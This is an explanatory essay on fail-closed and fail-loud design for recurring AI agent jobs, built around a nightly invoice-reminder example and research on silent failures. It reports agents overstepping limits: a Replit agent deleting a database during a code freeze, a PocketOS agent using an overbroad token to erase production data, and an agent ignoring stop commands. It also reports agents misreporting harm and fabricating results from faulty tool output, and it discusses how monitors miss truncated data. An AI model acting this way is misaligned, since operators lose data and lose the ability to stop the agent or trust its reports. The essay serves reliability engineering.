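# Fail-Closed Design and Loud Failure in Recurring AI Agent Jobs

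## What a recurring agent job is and the ways it can fail

A recurring agent job is a standing instruction that starts an AI agent on a schedule or in response to an event, with no person watching while it works. An AI agent here is a language model that can call tools, for example to read a mailbox, query a database or send a message, and that chooses its next step based on the results. Each execution of the job is called a run. The operator is the person or team responsible for the job and able to stop or repair it.

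As of late 2026, the large AI companies offer such jobs as an ordinary feature. In June, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a page for managing scheduled tasks. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) reports a limit of five active tasks on the Plus plan and 15 on Pro and Enterprise, each running at most once an hour. *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI opened the tool to free accounts and let paying users start a task from events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks in its agent Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, though it still labels them a research preview. It also has a version of Claude that works inside team chat, where a single message in a channel is enough to create a job, according to Anthropic's guide *Set up routines*.

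It is harder to say how many people run such jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. The share of active users who used saved, reusable instructions rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. These figures cover agent use in general. The paper does not count scheduled runs, and its measure of running time excludes non-interactive work such as batch scripts.

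### The parts of a job

A company that sells to other businesses on credit might have an agent that runs every night at 2 a.m. The agent searches the accounting system for overdue invoices, emails the customers who owe the money (about 40 on a usual night), and posts a summary for staff to read in the morning.

A trigger starts the run, and for the invoice job that trigger is a clock. Anthropic's scheduled tasks can also start from another program's web request or from an event in a code repository, and one task may have several triggers. The job's name and its scheduled time identify the run, so "invoice reminders, December 3, 2 a.m." is one run even if something launches it twice.

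The trigger normally opens a fresh session. The model receives the saved prompt and can look things up, but it starts with no memory of earlier runs. OpenAI's monitoring tasks are an exception, since they can remember earlier runs. If the agent emailed a customer yesterday, tonight's agent can find this out only if some system recorded the email and the agent checks that record. Anthropic tells users to write a self-contained prompt that explicitly defines success.

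The agent then works through tool calls. The model writes a request, such as one for all unpaid invoices due before today. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, carries out the request and returns the result. Because every action passes through the harness, it is the natural place for a gate, which is a check that must pass before the job uses a result or takes an action.

By default, Anthropic's setup form gives the agent access to every outside service the user has connected, and the agent can write to those services as well as read from them. In July 2026 Anthropic described runs as having no approval prompts. By November a second model was allowing or blocking actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval. After repeated blocks the run now stops and waits for someone to answer, which may take a while if it happens overnight.

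Some tool calls only read data, while others have side effects, which are changes outside the job itself, such as an email to a customer or a note on the customer's account. Ending the session does not unsend the email. In Claude Code, side effects carry the identity of whoever created the task. A job set up in a team channel uses the channel's connections instead, and Anthropic notes that it keeps running if its creator leaves the organization. An invoice job set up this way could then be left with nobody who considers it their responsibility.

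When the work is done, the model writes a final report. For the invoice job, this is the morning summary of how many reminders went out, how much money is outstanding, and which addresses bounced.

The scheduler keeps its own record of the run, with a status and usually a full transcript. In Anthropic's run history, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and work the agent could not complete appear only in the transcript. If the network settings had blocked all 40 reminders, the invoice job could still show a successful run.

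### Closed or open, loud or silent

Suppose the invoice job has one gate. Before sending any email, the harness fetches the day's bank payments and drops customers who have already paid. One night the login to the bank feed has expired, so the check cannot run.

A fail-closed design withholds the action when a check fails or cannot finish, so a job that emails payment reminders would send none. A fail-open design lets the action go ahead when the check fails to run, so the same job would send 40 reminders, including a few to people who had already paid. The two designs differ only when the check produces no result, because on a normal night the check runs and both follow its result.

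Whether anyone finds out about the failure is a separate question. A fail-loud job promptly sends its operator a specific signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The expired bank login can therefore have four outcomes.

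| | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | No emails go out. The operator gets a message: bank login expired, 40 reminders held. | No emails go out. The error sits in a log. Staff see no summary and assume a quiet night. |
| **Open** | 40 emails go out unchecked. The operator gets a message naming the skipped check and can apologize before the phone rings. | 40 emails go out unchecked. The summary looks the same as on any other morning. A customer who has paid is the first to notice. |

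A job that stops without telling anyone has failed closed but silently. Engineers can build such a job by accident because, once they have added a check that blocks it, they may feel that the safety work is finished. The check does prevent wrong emails to customers, but the login will not renew itself, so the company stops chasing its debts until someone notices the missing money. Anthropic's scheduler also fails closed when a user's GitHub connection lapses. It skips the runs that need the connection and turns the task off after 72 hours. This failure is loud only if the owner hears about it in time.

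Wu documents a case in which eight jobs failed open and silently. An automated tool had inserted a line into each job's script without the import it needed, so every script hit an error. A fail-open guard caught the error and skipped a new validation step in all eight, while the tests and syntax checks kept passing.

The phrase "in a form they can act on" is an important part of the definition. In the same system, an evening digest failed two days running, and the owner received an alert that read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The actual cause was an exhausted free quota at a backup model provider, but three layers of code had each removed part of that explanation before the alert reached the owner. Wu counts this among the silent failures, which seems right because the owner knew something had broken but not what to fix.

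A healthy job can also be silent by design. According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitoring tasks notify the user only when there is something to report, and one of Anthropic's sample prompts includes an instruction to skip days with nothing. This spares people useless messages, but they can't tell from the silence whether the job has stopped working or had nothing to report.

### Where the ideas come from

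Fail-closed design comes from a computer security principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (quoted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses access by default and allows it only under conditions the designer lists.

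They argued that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse access, which is safe because people will detect the failure quickly. If the mechanism works by exclusion instead, a mistake tends to make it allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The first half of that argument assumes that someone at the terminal wanted the file and will complain, so a wrong refusal comes to light quickly. In 1975 there usually was such a person. The invoice job has nobody at the terminal, so a wrong refusal can go unnoticed for as long as a wrong permission would. The designer of an unattended job therefore has to build a separate part that reports refusals. Massacci raises a different objection in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, arguing that denying access may no longer be a sufficient default for cars, planes and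 connected devices.

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray analyzed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 fault-tolerant machines made by his employer, Tandem Computers. System administration accounted for 42% of the failures and software for 25%, with hardware a minor contributor. For software, he recommended "fail-fast" modules, which check their inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. Such a module either works correctly or must "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating".

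Gray's rule requires a signal as well as a stop. He treats the two separately when he discusses hardware. A module either does the right thing or stops, and the system detects the stop because the module signals it, no longer sends a periodic "I AM ALIVE" message, or no longer resets a watchdog timer. On Tandem's machines, the signal went to a spare module, which took over within seconds. The invoice job has no spare, so its signal has to reach a person.

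Gray also distinguished reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing within the specified time. A fail-closed gate increases reliability but reduces availability, because when it stops a job from emailing the wrong customer, the right customer doesn't get the email either.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and explains how monitoring can miss a failure. Its model has a system, an application that uses it, and an observer inside the system that monitors its health and prompts repairs. Gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, so the observer doesn't prompt repairs.

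In their simplest example, the module that handles requests has jammed, but the module that sends the heartbeat, a regular "still running" message, keeps working. Clients get no service, yet the monitor reports that the machine is healthy. In a real Azure case, virtual machines had lost their outside network connection, but their heartbeats traveled by a local route that still worked, so monitoring missed the problem until a user reported it.

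The invoice job fits the model fairly well. Staff and customers are the application, and the scheduler's run history is the observer. If the history shows "Succeeded" for a night when no email went out, that is a gray failure. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what the application experiences, which here might be the number of reminders the mail server accepted.

### What an agent adds to an ordinary script

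An ordinary script usually stops when it hits an error its author did not plan for, and the scheduler receives a failure code. Someone has to write extra code to make the script catch errors and carry on, like the guard in Wu's eight scripts.

An agent can work around an error even if nobody programmed the workaround. The harness typically returns the error to the model as text, and the model chooses the next step. This is often what the operator wants. If the invoice search times out, the agent tries a narrower search and sends the reminders on time. But if the search stays down, the agent might use an old export it finds in a shared folder. It then sends forty emails about last month's debts, and every tool call after the first few succeeds. Gray's fail-fast module would have stopped at the failed search and signaled the failure. An instruction in the prompt to do the same leaves the decision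 to the model, whereas a gate in the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

The agent also writes the report on its own run. A script that crashes halfway leaves an error trace or a partial log, which is easy to recognize as a failure, but a model can describe a failed run as fluently as a successful one. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fitting but false. In one incident, the system turned cached error messages into an analysis of an industry crisis that had not happened. Wu presents this as a step beyond gray failure, in which the observer only lacks a signal, because the reader of such a report receives a false one.

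Wu collected 22 incidents over eight weeks, and 18 of them were failures that any scheduled script can have. They came from swallowed errors, wrong assumptions about the production machine and forgotten steps. One finished and tested daily job, for example, never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. Wu classified the other four as fabrication, though in one of these a plain fallback script produced the plausible text after the model call had failed.

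The sample is limited to one system, whose owner classified the incidents together with an AI collaborator. It includes only incidents that had a silent phase, so it cannot show what share of all failures are silent. It does suggest that an agent that replaces a script can still fail unnoticed in the ways the script could, and in one new way.

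## Why unnoticed failures cost more in jobs that repeat

If the invoice search stays down, each night the agent falls back on the old export, sends 40 wrong reminders and posts a summary that looks normal. The total number of wrong emails is 40 times the number of nights before someone notices.

### The expected number of bad runs

Suppose each bad run does harm *h*, here 40 wrong emails. If someone inspects a given run with probability *q*, and an inspection catches the fault with probability *c*, then each bad run has probability *qc* of exposing the fault. On average, it takes 1/(*qc*) bad runs to expose the fault, counting the one that exposes it, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The expected harm up to discovery is therefore *h*/(*qc*).

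Say an employee checks one run in seven against the accounting system and spots the fault in 80% of those checks. By the time the employee spots the fault, there have been an average of 1/(1/7 × 0.8) = 8.75 bad runs, which at 40 emails per run is 350 wrong emails. If the first bad run sets off an alarm and the operator stops the job before the next night, only 40 wrong emails go out, so the unnoticed failure leads to an average of 310 more.

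About half of such faults end within six runs, but roughly one in twenty lasts more than 25, which means over 1,000 emails. The average number of emails also depends heavily on *q*. It falls to 50 if the employee checks every run and rises to 1,500 if she checks one run in 30.

These figures hold if the fault does the same harm every night, the employee picks runs to check at random, each check has an independent 80% chance of catching the fault, and the job stops as soon as she catches it. If she checks every Monday instead, and the fault is equally likely to start on any day, the average drops to 5.75 runs and 230 emails, because she never goes more than a week between checks.

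The assumption that she has a fresh chance of catching a fault each time is much weaker. She may miss one fault in five because that kind of fault leaves no trace in what she reads, and if so, she will miss it every Monday. For such faults, *c* is zero and the expected number of bad runs has no limit.

Customer complaints can also reveal a fault. If one in 50 recipients of a wrong reminder complains, and staff trace the complaint to the job, there is a 55% chance that the first night's run exposes the fault. A failure is more likely to go unnoticed for long when it gives nobody anything odd to complain about, as when the job sends no reminders or a backup never gets written.

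Harm can also grow from run to run. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) gives the example of a file system that keeps too few copies of new files without reporting an error. The longer it runs, the more files a single disk failure could destroy.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

The most detailed measurements of silent failures in scheduled agent jobs come from Wu. The system Wu studied had been running on a single Mac since early March 2026, sending digests and alerts to its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. Wu's collection covers 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2. To be included, an incident had to reach production, go through a period when all the automated indicators were green, and end with a full written analysis of its causes.

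Wu first sorted the failures by the job that had failed, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final scheme has five classes, based on how the error escaped notice.

| Class | How the failure stays hidden | Incidents | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | The code works on the development machine, but the production machine behaves differently | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks |
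| Mistaken design assumptions | The code expects a file location or input format that production does not match | 4 | Days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | A layer of code discards the error or strips out its cause | 5 | Hours to days |
| Fabrication | The system turns corrupted input into plausible false output | 4 | Hours to days |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool lacks access and its empty result looks normal | 8 | Up to 60 days |

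The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Sixty days means about 60 bad runs in a nightly job and 1,440 in an hourly one. In the longest case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external drive. Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed had little to do with how complicated the code was. Failures lasted longest in places where no test runs, such as deployment, operating system permissions and the monitoring of the monitors themselves. Finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it, so leaving repair time out of these calculations makes little difference.

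The worst case may be longer than sixty days. The system was only about three months old when the collection ended, so no failure could have gone unnoticed for much longer than that. The collection also leaves out any failures that nobody had noticed by then.

People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that something seemed wrong, such as a shallow digest or an analysis that hadn't arrived the day before. The 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated rule checks kept passing through most of the incidents. The owner eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed.

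The collection includes only silent incidents, so it leaves out any error that a test caught early. Tests therefore score close to zero by construction, as Wu acknowledges, and the results don't show that people detect failures better than tests do. The 70% is also rough, since the same table describes other ways of discovery in words such as "high" and "rising". Wu also concedes that this owner may be unusually attentive. Similar faults could easily last longer in a company where staff skim the morning summary.

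Wu separates the causes of each incident into three layers. The trigger, such as a malformed character in a web page, starts the failure. The amplifier is a design weakness that spreads it. The concealer, such as a status file that always reads "ok", hides it. In the invoice job, the trigger is the broken search, the amplifier is the agent's freedom to use any file it finds, and the concealer is a summary that leaves out where the figures came from. In the calculation, the amplifier raises *h* and the concealer lowers *c*.

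Wu argues that repairing only the trigger achieves little, because new triggers will always come from outside the system, while its amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and under the designer's control. Every recurrence in the record followed a repair that fixed only the immediate bug. The missing import that disabled a check in eight scripts, for example, was a mistake the operators had fixed in one place two days earlier.

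The scheme is useful. Nearly every incident had all three layers, but this is weaker evidence for the scheme than it looks, because the template for the written analyses required them. No one outside the project repeated the sorting.

### When one run does all the damage

Nothing so far shows that silent failure is the main hazard. It would be if silent failures did more total harm than loud ones. The total for each kind is its frequency multiplied by the harm each failure accumulates. If both kinds do 40 emails' worth of harm per run, loud failures must be 8.75 times as common to do as much total harm. But a single run can do far more harm than 40 wrong emails, and then the multiplier matters much less.

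In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that it had deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work in "seconds".

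An alarm after the first bad run would have alerted Lemkin that the database was gone, but neither it nor a daily inspection would have prevented the deletion, because the deletion happened in that first run and these checks can only prevent later ones. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which keeps development mistakes away from live data; better rollback, which limits the damage afterward; and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

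Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* whether the shared database caused the data loss. They built an offline project in which running the test suite recreates a table in the production database, and asked agents to fix an unrelated bug. When an agent ran the tests to check its fix, it wiped 1,206 records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, no records were lost.

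Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, deleted nothing in three sessions each on the same task, and the models asked for permission first. That is encouraging, but asking for permission helps less when a job runs overnight and no one is there to answer.

The Replit incident is an imperfect counterexample. It was not a scheduled job, since Lemkin was working with the agent himself, and he got the data back even though the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and moved on, he might have lost the data permanently, so quick and accurate information still had some value after the deletion.

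On April 24, 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the production database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent had run into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It then used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the newest separate copy was months old, so PocketOS could not fully recover the data added since then.

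Noticing a failure in time also doesn't guarantee that someone can stop the agent. The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She noticed and sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand.

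Which hazard is larger depends on how often each occurs, as some invented figures show. If the invoice job develops one silent fault a month, and each fault sends 350 wrong emails, it sends 4,200 wrong emails a year. If losing the accounts database would harm the company as much as 20,000 wrong emails, the deletion becomes the larger hazard once it happens more often than about once every five years. Few operators could say confidently whether their agent would delete the database more or less often than that.

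### What incident data exist

To settle the question, researchers would need to count silent and loud failures in recurring agent jobs and measure the harm each did before it was discovered. No public dataset appears to provide this, and the closest available data support different conclusions.

Public incident collections contain many cases of sudden damage. Wang and colleagues gathered 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the incidents eligible for their replications, 72 caused harm in actual use, most without an attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches with 10 each. They acknowledge that the catalog probably over-represents events that people write about. Three weeks of slightly wrong payment reminders rarely make the news the way a deleted database does. Wu's collection has the opposite bias because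 it gathers silent failures.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assembled 487 records and warn that these cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. Their sources contain too little information on financial loss or reversibility to analyze either, and the coding scheme they describe has no field for how long a failure went unnoticed. Wu proposes that incident reports should always record that length of time and who noticed the failure. Coverage is also incomplete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two large public databases and found only six of 30 in both.

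*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though it is indirect. Of 36 publicly documented incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours, long enough for a nightly job to run about three times.

The sample is a poor match for recurring agent jobs. It mixes a lawyer's invented citations with the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, and Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm. One category, failures of the evaluation system itself, is silent by definition. The 53% is also a share of incidents, unweighted by how much harm each did.

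Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, do make the stronger claim. They studied the software that routes requests between applications and model providers, and concluded that its most severe failures are silent. Their catalog has five entries, two silent and three loud. They did not record severity separately because they held that detectability almost entirely determines it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. One of their loud failures, a storm of synchronized retries, made 25% of requests fail permanently.

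Sampling is better for ordinary software, where Lou and colleagues drew random samples of user-reported failures from nine widely used distributed systems, mostly databases and file systems. On average, 39% were silent, ranging from 20% to 57% across systems. Developers gave their two highest priority levels to 45% of the silent failures the researchers studied, compared with 23% of all sampled failures. This is the best available support for treating silence as a leading hazard, although a priority label is only a rough measure of accumulated harm, and none of these systems was an agent.

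The line between loud and silent failures is also less clear when an agent reports on its own work, because a sudden deletion can stay silent at least until someone opens the database. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

On this evidence, "main hazard" is too strong as a general claim, though it holds for jobs in which no single run can do much harm. An operator can check this by comparing the worst harm one run could do with *h*/(*qc*), the average harm a silent fault does before it is caught. If the invoice company has 2,000 customers on file, a run that emails all of them by mistake does more harm than 8.75 silent runs of 40 wrong emails each, or 350 in total. With a hard limit of 60 emails a night, the worst single run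 would send 60 wrong emails, while a silent fault that hit the limit every night would send 525 on average before the employee caught it.

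## How an error turns into a plausible result

When the invoice search fails, the accounting database returns an error to a wrapper, the small program that presents the database to the agent as a tool. The wrapper passes the error to the harness, the harness passes it to the model, and the model writes the morning summary, where a person can first read about the failure. Any of these programs can drop the error, remove its cause, or pass on something that looks like an ordinary result.

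### Errors that the code loses

The simplest way to lose an error is to catch it and do nothing. A programmer who doesn't want one bad query to crash the whole job might have the wrapper return an empty list whenever the database times out. The model then receives the same empty list it would get if everyone had paid, and reports that no invoices are due.

Wu found this kind of swallowed error in the code that was supposed to report problems. One function summarized the system's automated rule checks by counting those with the status "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error" and was not counted, so the audit reported that every rule held although some checks had crashed. A similar error prolonged the 60-day backup failure. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and their empty output was recorded as normal. The tools now record a denial separately from an empty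 result.

An error can also arrive without its cause, as in the "502" incident. The system had stopped sending requests to its main model provider after repeated failures, so the evening digest's request went to the backup provider. Daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free quota. The provider's reply gave that reason, and the reason then disappeared in three steps:

1. The adapter, which connects the system to its model providers, wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the standard web code for a bad response from another server. The reason was still in the body of the message.
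2. The proxy, the next program in line, read only the short text of the error and ignored the body.
3. The digest job's own code kept only the number and its standard name, so the owner received "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

Each step was reasonable by itself, but a 502 suggests a server problem that may clear up on its own. If the word "quota" had reached the owner, they would have known to move some daytime jobs or pay for more capacity. Wu proposes requiring every layer to pass on the original cause.

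### The invented platform crisis

In an agent system, a model may read an error and mistake it for part of the material it is meant to analyze. This happened in a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. In the first stage, a model extracted "signals" from the notes and the job stored them in a cache. In the second stage, a model read the cache and wrote an analysis for the owner.

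One night the notes included a malformed character from a web page. The code writing a request to the model crashed on that character, so the request went out incomplete and the adapter rejected it with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The first stage logged this error to standard output, the channel a program uses for its results. The calling script cached everything from that channel as signals.

The second model therefore received error messages instead of themes. It had been told to find connections, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to the owner as a routine digest.

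Wu broke the chain by adding `>&2` to the logging command, which sends its messages to standard error, a separate channel for diagnostics, so they can't end up among the results. Wu also had the code clean up malformed characters and added warnings to the prompts, but considers the redirection the main fix. But the redirection alone would not have made the failure loud. With the error messages gone, the second model would have written its digest from fewer notes, and the owner would not have noticed without a count of the notes processed.

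Accurate text can cause the same trouble if nothing marks its source. In another incident, a system alert ended up in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third, a digest job received a list of the day's research papers as background and announced a software release that had never happened.

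Wu argues that the models behaved as trained in these incidents and that the fault lay with the system that fed them the wrong text. This view is useful for finding repairs, but a more careful model could have flagged that the cache was full of errors.

### Missing data that arrives as a success

Sometimes data goes missing and no program reports an error. In 2020, Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious disease control, left thousands of positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily figures because of a fault in a routine data pipeline. The pipeline did not involve AI agents.

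Commercial laboratories sent their results as plain text files, and an automatic process copied them into spreadsheet templates for upload to a central system. The BBC's *Excel*, an article on the incident, explains that the agency's developers had chosen an old file format that holds only about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest.

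Between September 25 and October 2, Public Health England reported 50,786 COVID-19 cases and missed another 15,841, nearly a quarter of the combined total. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) dates three quarters of the missing cases to the last three days. Patients still received their results as normal, so they had no reason to complain. The delay affected their contacts, who could not have known that a contact tracer should have called them.

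Estimates of the harm differ widely. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the affected cases and found that tracing took about three days longer than for other cases. The virus spread somewhat more among contacts outside the household, but hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly. An earlier study, which they discuss, used regional trends to estimate more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. The 2023 study is more direct because it uses the affected records, but it misses contacts whom nobody named, and deaths were too rare to rule out a small effect.

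The agency's first repair was to split the data into smaller batches so that no template would fill up, which addresses only that cause of loss. Comparing the number of cases in the laboratory files with the number that reached the central system would have exposed the loss on the first day, whatever its cause.

Many of the tools that agents use have limits of this kind. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records to an agent, which then reports on "the records". They tested 15 scientific databases through an agent and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 77 arose in the database's interface or in the wrapper, before the agent had anything to interpret. The agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.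 They designed their tests around suspected faults, so the 91 cases don't show how common such failures are in everyday use. But Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found at least one silent failure in 11 of 15 public research interfaces.

An incomplete reply can also get past a gate. Suppose the bank feed returns only the first 100 of the day's 130 payments to the invoice job. The gate finds no problem, and the job sends reminders to some of the 30 customers missing from the list for bills they have already paid.

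### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents turn such failures into false answers. They built a test environment with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and wrote 30 tasks. The minimum number of tool calls needed ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. In each faulted run, they made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. They designed every task with another route to the answer. Four agents each ran every combination of task and compatible fault three times, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

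A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the known correct ones. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
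| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program stops with an error code | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
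| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Across all faults, 5.5% of DeepSeek-V4's runs ended in fabrication, compared with 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Agents that solved more tasks did not always fabricate less. Haiku was correct in 62.9% of runs, close to DeepSeek's 67.6%, but fabricated more than three times as often.

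Partial data was the most dangerous fault for every agent. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When permission was denied, agents usually reported that they could not get the data.

The 38.3% figure is probably too low for agents that actually received damaged data, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. For instance, some replies had only one row to begin with.

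Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so both shares are small. Most of the difference between faults comes from partial data, since fabrication rates for the other eight faults all fall between 6% and 17%.

### Silent ingestion

When a fault was permanent, agents fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call no more than once, and in 7.0% of runs where they repeated it at least three times. This suggests that agents don't invent answers because they have almost run out of steps after retrying a broken tool.

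That comparison is weaker than it looks, because calls that return partial data never visibly fail and those runs all fall into the low-retry group. Kaynar and colleagues therefore also looked at the 609 runs in which a tool had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The researchers use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent immediately accepts faulty data as valid, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on it. Too few agents repeated the call more than once to show whether doing so would have helped.

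To test whether the content of the tool's reply affected fabrication, the researchers changed only the reply and kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial. The rate for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error does little to stop a model that often invents answers anyway.

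The agents normally wrote out their thoughts before each action. When the researchers removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The overall share of correct answers barely changed, and the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore see the same success rate and miss that the remaining failures have become harder to notice.

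### Why two safeguards missed truncated data

Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The rate fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. When an agent adds up half a table, nothing signals that the total is invented, so the agent doesn't apply the instruction.

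The second safeguard was a monitor built around a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. It also checked the final answer. Ordinary code looked for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculated sums and averages from the retrieved rows. The model then judged only whether the agent had answered the right question. If the answer failed a check, the agent had one chance to revise it.

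An earlier version only asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The redesigned monitor did much better, raising correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cutting fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. However, it made an average of 6.4 model calls per run and lowered Haiku's rate of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points.

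With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The step-by-step review began after an error, and a truncated reply contains no error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The final check couldn't help much either, because recalculating from the rows the agent had received gives the same false total of $32,000. Only information from outside the reply, such as the number of rows in the original table, could reveal the mistake.

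### Whether stronger models avoid the problem

The four agents were not among the strongest models of late 2026. The Llama models date from 2024, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Newer models may notice missing data more often. DeepSeek's low overall fabrication rate gives some reason to expect this, but even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

Tests suggest that stronger models are less likely to repeat false data from their tools, but still often do. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct value in web search results with a plausible wrong one. The 14 models tested repeated the wrong value in 68.0% of cases on average. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of questions, did so about half the time.

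These four models adopted the false value for 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. An agent often has good reason to trust a search result over its memory, because facts change. But reasoning records from the wider study show that an agent could doubt a result, mention the correct answer, and still give the user the false one without a warning.

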